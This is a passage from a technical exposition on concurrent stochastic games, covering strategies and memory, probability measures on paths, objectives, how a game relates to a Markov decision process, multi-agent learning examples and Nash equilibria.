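| **Finite-memory** | Wait for two slots, then transmit. | Transmit with probability 1/4 in the first slot and 1/2 in every later slot. |
| **Dependent on the whole history** | Wait in RR. In RD, wait for as many slots as the users spent in RR, then transmit. | Transmit in slot $k$ with probability $1/(k+1)^2$. |

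Main and Randour describe a finite-memory strategy as a Mealy machine, a device with finitely many memory states. At each step, one function picks an action (or a distribution over actions) based on the memory state and the game state. Another function then updates the memory state based on what just happened. For example, user 1 needs three memory states, 0, 1 and 2, to wait for two slots and then transmit. The machine starts in 0, moves up by one after each slot until it reaches 2, and transmits only in 2. A memoryless strategy needs only one memory state.

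No such machine can follow the pure strategy in the last row. The users might spend any number of slots in RR, and a machine with ten memory states would enter RD in the same memory state for at least two of the numbers from 1 to 11. It would wait equally long in both cases, although the strategy requires different waits. Computers have finite memory, so designers prefer strategies that such a machine can follow, but some limit-average games require unlimited memory.

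Henzinger and Thejaswini use strategies with memory horizon $k$, which may depend on the whole history for the first $k$ steps and are memoryless from then on. The memoryless rule used after step $k$ can differ from one history to another. Waiting for two slots and then transmitting has memory horizon 2.

In all of these definitions, a player who randomises does so afresh at each step. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy. In a mixed strategy, the player instead picks a pure strategy at random before the game and follows it throughout. For example, instead of tossing a coin in every slot, user 1 can choose one slot in advance, slot $k$ with probability $1/2^k$, and transmit then.

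Kuhn's theorem guarantees that every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy and vice versa, if players never forget what they have observed and done. The theorem relies on unlimited memory, and Main and Randour show that the equivalence fails for finite-memory strategies. A machine that randomises only its initial memory state can choose among only finitely many pure strategies, but reproducing a strategy that tosses a coin in every round takes infinitely many. Randomising the memory updates as well allows some strategies that finite-memory machines cannot reproduce by randomising actions alone.

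### From strategies to probabilities

Given a strategy profile $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$, with one strategy for each player, and a starting state, only chance remains. The probability of a history $\pi = s_0 \xrightarrow{a_0} \cdots \xrightarrow{a_{m-1}} s_m$ that begins in the starting state is

$$\mathbf{P}^\sigma(\pi) = \prod_{t=0}^{m-1} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i(\pi_t)(a_t(i)) \right) \delta(s_t, a_t)(s_{t+1}),$$

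where $\pi_t$ is the part of $\pi$ that ends in $s_t$, and $a_t(i)$ is player $i$'s action in $a_t$. Each step contributes the probability of every player's choice, given the history up to that point, and the probability of the transition that follows.

Suppose that, while they have energy, user 1 transmits with probability 1/2 in every slot and user 2 with probability 1/3. In RR, the joint actions then have these probabilities:

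| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 transmits** | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **User 1 waits** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The history in which both users wait and then only user 1 transmits has probability $1/3 \cdot 1/3 = 1/9$, since both transitions are certain once the users have acted. If both transmit in the first slot, which has probability $1/6$, the messages get through with probability $q$, so that history has probability $q/6$.

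When all the strategies in a profile are memoryless, as here, the game becomes a Markov chain on the original states. Its transition probabilities are

$$P_\sigma(s, s') = \sum_{a} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i(s)(a_i) \right) \delta(s, a)(s'),$$

where the sum covers the joint actions available in $s$. From RR, the chain stays in RR with probability 1/3 and goes to DR with probability 1/3, to RD with probability 1/6, to DD with probability $q/6$ and to FF with probability $(1-q)/6$. For strategies with memory, one can take whole histories as the states of the chain, which may then have infinitely many states.

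### Independent randomisation

As in one-shot games, the players in a CSG randomise independently within each step, given the history. Over several steps, however, one player's actions can depend on another's, as when user 1 waits until user 2 has transmitted.

Because the players randomize independently, they cannot produce every distribution over joint actions. For example, without a shared coin toss, the users cannot ensure that exactly one of them transmits in the first slot, with each equally likely to do so. When they choose independently, they can rule out a collision only if at least one user transmits with probability 0, and that user then cannot be the one who transmits.

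How much this can cost depends on the game. Brice and colleagues describe two robots that have to push an object through one side of a sliding door. At each step, both robots choose left or right while an opponent decides which side is open. If the robots choose different sides, the object breaks. If they agree on the closed side, they can try again. With a shared coin that the opponent cannot see, they always agree and have an even chance at each step, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. With separate fair coins, each step brings success with probability 1/4, a broken object with probability 1/2 and another try with probability 1/4. The robots therefore succeed with probability

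$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/2} = \frac13,$$

and no other pair of strategies can guarantee them more.

The loss is much smaller in an example from *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026). One of two robots has to slip through a door while a guard scans one of them at a time. They fail if both go at once, but if the guard catches one going alone, they can try again. If each robot goes with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step, they succeed at that step with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ and fail with probability $\epsilon^2$, whichever robot the guard scans. Their overall chance of success is $1-\epsilon$, which they can bring as close to 1 as they like by lowering $\epsilon$.

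### Probabilities of infinite paths

Many questions about a game concern the whole infinite path, such as whether the users ever collide. Assigning a probability to each infinite path is not enough to answer them. For example, if two players repeat matching pennies forever with fair coins, any particular sequence of $k$ joint actions has probability $1/4^k$, so every infinite path has probability 0 even though one of them must occur.

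The standard solution assigns probabilities to sets of paths. For each history $\pi$, the cylinder $C(\pi)$ is the set of all infinite paths that begin with $\pi$, and its probability is $\mathbf{P}^\sigma(\pi)$. These probabilities are consistent because the players' choice probabilities and the transition probabilities each add up to 1, so the probabilities of all one-step extensions of $\pi$ add up to $\mathbf{P}^\sigma(\pi)$.

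By Carathéodory's extension theorem, exactly one probability measure on the infinite paths gives every cylinder its probability. This measure is defined on the σ-algebra generated by the cylinders, which is the smallest collection of sets that contains them and is closed under complements and countable unions. All the objectives below use only sets in this σ-algebra.

To find the probability that the users ever collide, we can add up the cylinders in which they do. A collision in slot $k+1$ comes after $k$ slots in which both wait, so with the strategies above the total is

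$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(\frac13\right)^k \cdot \frac16 = \frac14.$$

If there is no collision, both messages eventually get through with probability 1, because a user who still has energy keeps transmitting with the same positive probability in every slot. The game therefore reaches DD with probability $3/4 + q/4$.

The probability that both wait forever is the limit of $(1/3)^k$, which is 0. But a positive chance of transmitting in every slot doesn't always guarantee that someone eventually does. Suppose user 2 always waits in RR, and user 1 transmits in slot $k$ with probability $1/(k+1)^2$. The probability that user 1 is still waiting after $n$ slots is

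$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} \left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)},$$

which tends to 1/2. So with probability 1/2, user 1 never transmits.

### Objectives

An objective is a random variable $X$ on the infinite paths: it assigns a number, or possibly infinity, to each of them. Its expected value under profile $\sigma$ from state $s$ is $\mathbb{E}^\sigma_s(X)$, which a player may want to maximise or minimise. Let $T$ be a set of target states, and let $r_t = r_A(s_t, a_t) + r_S(s_t)$ be the reward at step $t$. The main objectives are:

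- Reaching $T$ within $k$ steps: $X = 1$ if $s_t \in T$ for some $t \le k$, and $X = 0$ otherwise.
- Reaching $T$ ever: $X = 1$ if $s_t \in T$ for some $t$, and $X = 0$ otherwise.
- Reward until $T$: $X = \sum_{t=0}^{m-1} r_t$, where $m$ is the first step with $s_m \in T$, and $X = \infty$ if there is no such step.
- Discounted sum: $X = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.
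- Limit average: $X = \liminf_{k \to \infty} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t$.

For the first two, the expected value is simply the probability of reaching the target.

The table shows the results of these formulas for three plays of the channel game. The target is DD, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is the earlier measure of delay, which counts the slots in which someone still has energy.

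| Objective | User 1 delivers in slot 2, user 2 in slot 3 | Both fail in slot 1 | Both wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching DD within 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching DD ever | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward until DD | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Discounted sum | 2.71 | 1 | 10 |
| Limit average | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Deadlines can make memory useful. Suppose that $q = 0$ and user 2 transmits with probability 1/2 in every slot spent in RR, while user 1 wants to deliver before a deadline. With one slot left, user 1 should transmit, which succeeds with probability 1/2. With two slots left, user 1 does better to wait. User 2 then transmits with probability 1/2 and leaves the channel free for the last slot. Otherwise, user 1 still has a 1/2 chance in that slot, so its overall probability of delivering is 3/4. The best action in RR therefore depends on how many slots are left. For objectives with a deadline, Kwiatkowska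 and colleagues compute strategies with a separate distribution for each state and time step.

Because the third objective assigns an infinite value to missing the target, any positive probability of missing it makes the expected reward infinite. This happens with our two users whenever $q$ is below 1, since a failed collision leaves them in FF forever. If we count FF as a target too, the expected delay is 3.5 slots.

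Rewards in any finite stretch of play do not affect the limit average. It is defined with the limit inferior because the averages may not converge. If the rewards are one 0, then two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, the average keeps moving between values near 1/3 and 2/3, so the limit inferior is 1/3 and the limit superior is 2/3. Asadi and Chatterjee note that using the limit superior instead does not change the value of a two-player zero-sum game. They also treat reaching a target as a special case of the limit average, in which the target states are absorbing and have reward 1, and all other states have reward 0.

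Each player $i$ may have a different objective $X_i$. User 1 might want to deliver a message at any time, while user 2 has to deliver within two slots. With the strategies above and $q = 1/2$, user 1 succeeds with probability 7/8 and user 2 with probability 4/9.

Objectives can also combine several conditions. Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, considers two robots that start in opposite corners of a grid and each try to reach the other's corner. Robot $i$'s objective is 1 if it gets there within $k$ steps without the robots crashing first, and 0 otherwise. Both robots can score 1 on the same path, so their interests are not opposed. A two-player zero-sum game needs only one objective, just as a matrix game needs only one matrix.

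## How does a strategy differ from a policy in a Markov decision process?

A strategy in a CSG, like a policy in an MDP, assigns a distribution over the available actions to every finite history. In a CSG with a single player, a strategy is a policy. In an MDP, a policy and a starting state determine the probability of everything that follows. When a game has several players, these probabilities also depend on the other players' strategies, because one player's strategy determines only that player's entry in each joint action.

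### What one strategy leaves open

A memoryless policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, because averaging over the actions that the policy might pick leaves only chance. Averaging over player 1's actions in a CSG, for a memoryless strategy $\sigma_1$, gives

$$\delta_{\sigma_1}(s, (a_2, \dots, a_n))(s') = \sum_{a_1 \in A_1(s)} \sigma_1(s)(a_1)\, \delta(s, (a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n))(s').$$

The result still depends on $a_2, \dots, a_n$, so it is the transition function of another CSG, with $n-1$ players. Averaging over player 2's actions removes a second player. Doing this for all but one player leaves an MDP, and doing it for every player leaves a Markov chain.

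A player's expected payoff therefore depends on the whole strategy profile. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a two-state zero-sum game. In the first state the players play matching pennies, and in the second they play the following matrix game, whose entries are player 1's rewards.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | −1 |

Every joint action leads to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose that player 1 shows heads with probability 0.8 in the first state and picks Top with probability 0.8 in the second, while player 2 shows heads with probability 0.25 in the first and picks Left with probability 0.25 in the second. Player 1 expects a reward of −0.3 on each visit to the first state and 1.75 on each visit to the second. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are player 1's expected discounted totals starting from each state, then $V_1 = -0.3 + 0.9\,V_2$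 and $V_2 = 1.75 + 0.9\,V_1$, which gives $V_1 \approx 6.71$.

That number depends on player 2's strategy as well as player 1's. If player 2 switches to always showing tails and always picking Left, player 1 earns −1.26 with the same strategy. The table compares player 1's strategy with two others.

| Player 1's strategy | Payoff against the original player 2 | Payoff against the worst player 2 for this strategy |
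|---|---|---|
| Heads and Top with probability 0.8 each | 6.71 | −1.26 |
| Heads and Top with probability 0.5 each | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Always tails and always Top | 13.29 | −5.26 |

The two columns rank the strategies in opposite orders. An MDP would have only one column, because no other player can change a policy's reward. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes the usual way to choose a column when two players have opposite goals, which is to judge each strategy by the opponent against which it does worst. This favours the cautious strategy in the middle row. The standard is sensible against an opponent who wants player 1 to lose, but it gives up a lot of reward against one who will keep playing the original strategy regardless.

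### The MDP that one player faces

When the other players' strategies are known, the question of what to do has a definite answer. Suppose every player $j$ other than $i$ follows a memoryless strategy $\sigma_j$, the game is in state $s$, and player $i$ takes action $a_i$. Because the players randomise independently, the others choose the actions $a_{-i} = (a_j)_{j \ne i}$ with probability $\prod_{j \ne i} \sigma_j(s)(a_j)$. Averaging over these choices gives

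$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Bigl( \prod_{j \neq i} \sigma_j(s)(a_j) \Bigr)\, \delta(s, (a_i, a_{-i}))(s'),$$

$$r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Bigl( \prod_{j \neq i} \sigma_j(s)(a_j) \Bigr)\, r(s, (a_i, a_{-i})),$$

where $r(s, a) = r_A(s, a) + r_S(s)$ is the reward that player $i$ cares about. Both quantities depend only on $s$ and $a_i$, so together they define an MDP with player $i$ as its decision-maker. Asadi and Chatterjee use the two-player case of these formulas, in which fixing player 1's strategy leaves an MDP for player 2.

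In the game, player $i$ can also react to the others' earlier actions, which the MDP does not record. This gives the player no advantage, because memoryless opponents choose their next actions from the current state alone, so their past actions affect the future only through that state. An optimal policy of the MDP is therefore a best response to the others' strategies, as Garrido-Merchán states. For a discounted objective, Blackwell's result on MDPs implies that at least one best response is pure and memoryless. A profile of memoryless strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy is an optimal policy in the MDP that the others' strategies create.

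The channel game shows how much this MDP can change with the opponent. Suppose that user 1 wants to deliver a message at some time, no matter when, and that simultaneous transmissions succeed with probability $q = 1/2$. User 2 transmits in RR with probability 1/3 in each slot. For as long as user 1 has a message to send, user 1 faces this MDP:

| State | User 1's action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
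| RR | $t_1$ | DR with probability 2/3, DD with probability 1/6, FF with probability 1/6 |
| RR | $w_1$ | RR with probability 2/3, RD with probability 1/3 |
| RD | $t_1$ | DD |
| RD | $w_1$ | RD |

User 1 has delivered the message in DR and DD and has failed for good in FF. Transmitting at once in RR succeeds with probability $2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6$. Waiting until user 2 has transmitted succeeds with probability 1, since user 2 is sure to transmit eventually and then leaves the channel free. So user 1's best response is to wait in RR and transmit in RD.

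Now suppose that user 2 never transmits. In RR, $t_1$ leads to DR with certainty, and $w_1$ leads back to RR. Transmitting at once therefore succeeds with probability 1, while waiting for user 2, which was perfect against the first opponent, succeeds with probability 0.

No strategy of user 1 is certain to succeed against both. To guarantee delivery when user 2 never transmits, user 1 must be certain to transmit in RR eventually. But the first kind of user 2 might transmit in the same slot. User 1 can come close to certain success against both by waiting for ten slots and then transmitting. The message then gets through with probability 1 when user 2 never transmits, and with probability $1 - (2/3)^{10}/6 \approx 0.997$ when user 2 transmits with probability 1/3. Against a third kind of user 2, who also waits for ten slots and then transmits, the probability falls to 1/2.

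Some games have a strategy that is best against everyone, such as defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the players repeat that game and can remember earlier rounds, no such strategy exists.

### Opponents with memory

Consider the prisoner's dilemma repeated forever in a game with one state. Player 2 plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying player 1's previous action. Player 1 discounts with $\gamma = 0.6$. As Garrido-Merchán shows, player 1 faces an MDP with two states, C and D, for what player 2 will do next. Player 1's action in each round becomes the state in the next. The Bellman equation reads

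$$V(C) = \max\{3 + 0.6\,V(C),\; 5 + 0.6\,V(D)\}, \qquad V(D) = \max\{0.6\,V(C),\; 1 + 0.6\,V(D)\},$$

where the first entry in each maximum is for cooperating and the second for defecting. The solution is $V(C) = 7.8125$ and $V(D) = 4.6875$, which player 1 achieves by defecting in C and cooperating in D. Player 1 therefore alternates between the two actions, starting with a defection. Always cooperating would earn 7.5, and always defecting would earn 6.5. For discount factors above 2/3, always cooperating becomes the best response, because player 1 then gives enough weight to the round in which player 2 retaliates.

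The alternating rule is a memoryless policy in the two-state MDP, but it requires memory in the game, which has only one state, so player 1 has to remember the previous action in order to alternate. A memoryless strategy can earn at most about 7.54 against tit-for-tat, by cooperating with probability 5/6 in every round. Some pure, memoryless policy is guaranteed to be optimal in the MDP, whose states include the opponent's memory, but this guarantee can fail for the states of the original game.

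The same construction works whenever the others have finite memory. If player $j$ follows a machine whose set of memory states is $M_j$, player $i$ faces an MDP with the states

$$S \times \prod_{j \neq i} M_j.$$

This can make the MDP much larger than the game. If user 2 waits ten slots before transmitting, that strategy needs 11 memory states, so the five states of the channel game become up to 55. If the opponents' strategies depend on the whole history and cannot be described with finite memory, the histories themselves can serve as states, but there are infinitely many of them.

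To use the larger MDP, player $i$ has to know the other players' current memory states. Player $i$ can often work these out. Tit-for-tat's memory, for example, is player 1's last action. More generally, anyone who knows a machine that updates its memory without randomising can work out its current memory state from the history. But if the other players' memory updates are random, their memory states may stay hidden. Garrido-Merchán points out that player $i$ then faces a partially observable MDP, in which the decision-maker receives only indirect evidence about part of the state.

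Hidden memory can remove the best response altogether. Suppose that user 2 secretly tosses a fair coin before the game to decide between never transmitting and transmitting with probability 1/3 in every slot. If user 1 could see the result, user 1 could choose the right response and deliver with certainty. Without seeing it, user 1 learns something from each silent slot. After $k$ slots in which both users have waited, the probability that user 2 will never transmit is

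$$\frac{1}{1 + (2/3)^k},$$

which rises from 1/2 at the start to about 0.88 after five slots and 0.98 after ten. If user 1 waits for up to $k$ slots and then transmits, the message gets through with probability $1 - (2/3)^k/12$. A longer wait is always better, yet waiting forever succeeds only half the time. User 1 can therefore get as close to certainty as desired but cannot reach it, since that would take a strategy that is certain to succeed against both kinds of user 2. When the decision-maker sees the full state of a finite MDP, by contrast, some policy always achieves the highest possible probability of reaching a target.

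### Why randomising can be necessary

In a discounted game, a player whose opponents use fixed, memoryless strategies does not need to randomise, because the resulting MDP has a pure optimal policy. The player may need to randomise when an opponent can respond to their strategy. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent who knows the player's pure strategy can win every round.

Suppose player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the coin before choosing. We can write this as a turn-based game with one state where only player 1 chooses and two states, one for each side of the coin, where only player 2 chooses. Player 2 always wins by showing the other side, even if player 1 tosses the coin, because player 2 sees how it landed. If player 1 instead sees player 2's coin first, player 1 always wins by copying it. The table gives the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee in each version.

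| Who sees the other's coin first | With pure strategies only | With randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Neither player | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 | +1 | +1 |

Randomising makes a difference only in the middle row. There, even if player 2 knows that player 1 tosses a fair coin, player 2 cannot exploit it. Randomising protects a player whose strategy the opponent can predict, as long as the opponent cannot see the current action.

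Littman gives the same explanation for games with many states. Players randomise because they are uncertain about the opponent's current move and must avoid being "second guessed". In two-player zero-sum games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as the best randomised one. Only one player chooses at each state of such a game, so finding the best action means taking a maximum or a minimum over a list of numbers, much as in an MDP. When both players choose at once, finding the best strategy means solving a matrix game.

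Littman tested how much this matters with a small version of soccer. Two players on a four-by-five grid choose at the same time whether to step in one of four directions or stand still, and the game carries out their moves in random order. A player who tries to step onto the other's square stays put, and the other player then has the ball. If an attacker always makes the same choice in a given position, a defender who knows that choice can block them forever. An attacker who randomises between standing still and stepping aside is sure to find an opening eventually.

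Littman trained four strategies for a million steps each. Two came from Q-learning, a method for MDPs that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience and produces deterministic policies. The other two came from minimax-Q, a variant that estimates the value of every pair of actions and solves a matrix game in each state, so its strategies can randomise. For each method, one learner trained against an opponent that moved at random and one against a second learner of the same kind. Littman then fixed each strategy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it, which amounts to searching for an optimal policy in the MDP that the fixed strategy creates. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each strategy won.

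| Strategy | Against random moves | Against a hand-built strategy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random moves | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random moves | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against another learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four strategies perform almost identically against random moves. Their results differ more against the hand-built opponent, but those results are misleading. The strategy with the best result, 76.3%, happened to have a perfect defence against that opponent, and it won no games against its challenger. Every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, and the challengers found it. The minimax-Q strategies should have broken even with their challengers if they had been optimal. Littman attributes the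 shortfall to training that stopped too early.

### One controller for all the players

Fixing the other players' strategies is one way to get an MDP from a CSG. Another is to replace all the players with a single controller who picks the joint action. The states and the transition function stay the same, and the controller's actions in $s$ are the joint actions available there. Every strategy profile corresponds to a policy of the controller, but the controller also has policies that no profile can reproduce, because it can correlate the players' actions.

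If all players have the same discounted payoff, this extra freedom does not raise the best attainable payoff. The controller's MDP has a pure, memoryless optimal policy, which names one joint action in each state. If each player takes their own part of that joint action, the resulting profile of pure strategies has the same payoff. Garrido-Merchán cautions that other optimal policies of the controller may not split into separate strategies for the players. In the channel game, for instance, a controller who wants both messages delivered could toss a coin to decide which user goes first.

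The argument applies only when the team has no outside opponent. The two robots at the sliding door, for example, must coordinate while staying unpredictable to an opponent, so they do worse as separate players than under one controller.

A single controller is also useful for proving bounds, even in games where the players' goals differ. Henzinger and Thejaswini study stopping games, which end with probability 1 whatever the players do, and ask how long such a game might last. They let a controller choose all the actions and try to keep the game going. The controller's best policy for this can be pure. If there are $N$ non-terminal states, then from each of them at least one possible course of play must reach a terminal state within $N$ steps, since otherwise the controller could keep the game going forever. Each transition along the way has probability at least $p_{\min}$, the smallest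 positive transition probability in the game. The game therefore ends within $N$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^N$, and it is still going after $kN$ steps with probability at most

$$\left(1 - p_{\min}^N\right)^k.$$

The players' strategies amount to one of the controller's policies, so they cannot make the game last longer than this bound allows.

The controller's MDP does not explain how separate players would arrive at the best joint action. In Garrido-Merchán's one-state example, two players each choose action 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the number in the cell for that pair of actions.

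| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A controller picks (0, 0) and gets 10. For separate players, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are all equilibria, with payoffs of 10, 6 and 4. If a player has no idea what the other will do and treats the three actions as equally likely, action 0 has an expected payoff of $(10 - 20 + 0)/3 \approx -3.33$, action 1 about −4.67 and action 2 about 1.33. The player therefore chooses action 2, and if both players reason this way, they get 4. Neither can then gain by switching alone, because any other action against action 2 gives 0.

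How confident would a player have to be to try for 10? If the partner picks actions 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, action 0 beats action 2 when $10p_0 - 20p_1 > 4p_2$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

$$p_0 > \frac{2}{7} + \frac{8}{7}\,p_1.$$

If the partner never picks action 1, a probability of just over 29% for action 0 is enough. If there is a 20% chance that the partner picks action 1, the probability of action 0 must be more than 51%. The risk of the −20 penalty can keep the players from the best outcome, even though the penalty never occurs when they coordinate successfully.

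The idea comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, whose original penalty game has a further difficulty:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Here $k$ is zero or negative. There are two best joint actions, (0, 0) and (2, 2), so even players who fully understand the game and want the same thing have to coordinate on one. If each picks action 0 or action 2 with equal probability, their expected payoff is $5 + k/2$, which is −45 for $k = -100$. Action 1 is much safer but never earns more than 2. A controller that chooses both actions can simply pick either optimal pair. Separate players need something that the controller's MDP does not contain, such as a convention, a chance to talk beforehand or a shared history of play.

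### Are the other players just part of the environment?

As long as the other players' strategies $\sigma_j$ stay fixed, player $i$ can treat those players as one more source of chance, like slipping in the corridor, and does not even need to know that they exist. But the formulas for $P_i$ and $r_i$ both contain $\sigma_j$, so if the others change their strategies, player $i$ has a different MDP to solve.

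Suppose that the two users play the channel game repeatedly from RR, with $q = 1/2$, and that each wants to deliver a message in every game. Before each new game, both switch to a best response to the strategy that the other has just used. In the first game, both transmit immediately, collide, and succeed with probability 1/2. Each then calculates that waiting for the other to transmit would have succeeded with certainty. So in the second game both wait, and no message gets through. If they give up after a long wait, each calculates that transmitting immediately would have succeeded with certainty, so in the third game they collide again.

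Each user correctly finds an optimal policy for the MDP that the other's last strategy created, but by the time they use it, the other has switched strategy too, which changes the MDP. If just one of them had switched after the first game, both messages would have got through in every later game.

Formally, even an opponent who learns can count as part of a fixed environment. A rule for adjusting behaviour to past play assigns a distribution over actions to every history, so it is a strategy with memory in one long game made up of all the separate ones. Anyone who knew the rule and could keep track of the learner's memory would again face an MDP, with that memory included in the state. In the example, if user 1 knows how user 2 adapts, user 1 can keep transmitting immediately. User 2 will wait from the second game onwards, and both messages will always get through. Treating others as part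 of the environment fails for a player who looks only at the state of the game and expects the same action to keep having the same consequences. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), calls this the "moving target problem". The environment may be stationary in principle, but each agent experiences changing rewards and transitions because the others are learning too.

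Independent learners are in this position. Claus and Boutilier define them as learners that apply a method such as Q-learning to their own actions and rewards and ignore everyone else. The usual proof that Q-learning finds an optimal policy assumes a fixed MDP, so it does not cover several independent learners at once, although they may still do well. In the simplest game Claus and Boutilier tested, two players get 10 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. Learners who also observed their partner's actions did only slightly better. In the penalty game, the chance of reaching a payoff of 10 fell as the penalty grew. For more general games, convergence depends on the structure of the payoffs. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026)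 cites guarantees for two-player zero-sum games and for Markov potential games, in which a single function captures how each player's payoff responds to a change in that player's strategy. Without such structure, independent learners may be unable to approximate even a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently, which is a weaker goal than Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may be correlated and no player gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) prove that independent learners cannot always find accurate approximations of these equilibria in polynomial time, under an assumption about how hard equilibria are to compute.

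The table sets policies and strategies side by side.

| | Policy in an MDP | Player's strategy in a CSG |
|---|---|---|
| **What it assigns to each history** | A distribution over the decision-maker's actions | A distribution over that player's actions |
| **What a memoryless one leaves** | A Markov chain | A game among the other players, or an MDP if there is only one other player |
| **Expected payoff from a given state** | Fixed by the policy | Depends on the other players' strategies |
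| **What "best" means** | Optimal, with no reference to anyone else | Usually a best response to particular strategies, or best in the worst case |
| **Need for randomising, if payoffs are discounted** | None | None for a best response to fixed, memoryless strategies, but possibly needed for a guarantee or an equilibrium |
| **Need for memory, if payoffs are discounted** | None | None for a best response to memoryless strategies, but possibly needed against players with memory |
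| **Effect of an action in a given state** | Always the same probabilities | Changes when the other players change their behaviour |

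## What counts as a solution, and why do discounted games always have one?

In an MDP, an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. Games need a different standard because how well a strategy does depends on the other players' strategies. When two players have directly opposed goals, the standard is how much each can guarantee. In other games, the usual solution is a profile in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Every CSG with discounted objectives has a solution of the appropriate kind, and memoryless strategies are enough to achieve it.

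### Values and optimal strategies

Suppose that player 1 wants to maximise the expected value of an objective $X$ and player 2 wants to minimise it. From state $s$, the best guarantee for player 1 and the best guarantee for player 2 are

$$\underline{v}(s) = \sup_{\sigma_1} \inf_{\sigma_2} \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_s(X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{v}(s) = \inf_{\sigma_2} \sup_{\sigma_1} \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}_s(X).$$

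The supremum and infimum replace the maximum and minimum because a player may get arbitrarily close to a number without being able to reach it. As in a matrix game, $\underline{v}(s)$ cannot exceed $\overline{v}(s)$. If the two numbers are equal in every state, the game is determined for $X$, and the common number at $s$ is the game's value from that state, $\mathrm{val}(s)$.

Matching pennies is not determined if players can use only pure strategies, since $\underline{v} = -1$ and $\overline{v} = +1$. Every finite two-player CSG is determined for reachability, discounted and limit-average objectives if players may randomise. Asadi and Chatterjee assemble this theorem from the work of several people.

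A strategy of player 1 is optimal if it guarantees at least $\mathrm{val}(s)$ from every state $s$, and ε-optimal if it guarantees at least $\mathrm{val}(s) - \varepsilon$. The definitions for player 2 are symmetric. For example, if two players repeat rock-paper-scissors and player 1 wants to win a round before player 2 does, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the value as 1/2. Picking each move with probability 1/3 in every round is optimal for both players. A player who always picks rock cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning, because the opponent can always pick paper.

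### Equilibria in games over time

With more than two players, or with goals that are not opposed, each player $i$ has a separate objective $X_i$ to maximise. A profile $\sigma$ is an ε-equilibrium from state $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma}_s(X_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i})}_s(X_i) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } \sigma_i',$$

where $(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i})$ is the profile in which player $i$ switches to $\sigma_i'$ and the others stay with $\sigma$. A Nash equilibrium is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. The condition covers every strategy $\sigma_i'$, including those with unlimited memory, even if $\sigma$ itself is memoryless. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, for instance, define equilibria of discounted games in this way.

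In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium is a pair of optimal strategies. If $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is an equilibrium with payoff $v$ to player 1, then player 2 cannot push the payoff below $v$ against $\sigma_1$, and player 1 cannot raise it above $v$ against $\sigma_2$, so both strategies are optimal. Conversely, neither player can gain by deviating from a pair of optimal strategies. All equilibria therefore have the same payoff, and the players can choose their optimal strategies separately.

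Other games lack both properties. In the channel game, if each user wants to deliver a message eventually, there is one equilibrium in which user 1 transmits first and another in which user 2 does. If each user follows the equilibrium in which the other goes first, both wait forever and no message gets through. If each follows the equilibrium in which they themselves go first, they collide and succeed only with probability $q$.

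The equilibria change if each user instead wants to be among the first to deliver. When $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, both users transmit immediately in every equilibrium. Against a user who transmits in the first slot with probability $x > 0$, transmitting succeeds with probability $1 - x + xq$, whereas waiting succeeds with probability at most $1 - x$. If both users waited in the first slot, at least one would not be certain of success, and that user could become certain by transmitting alone.

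### Equilibria from every state

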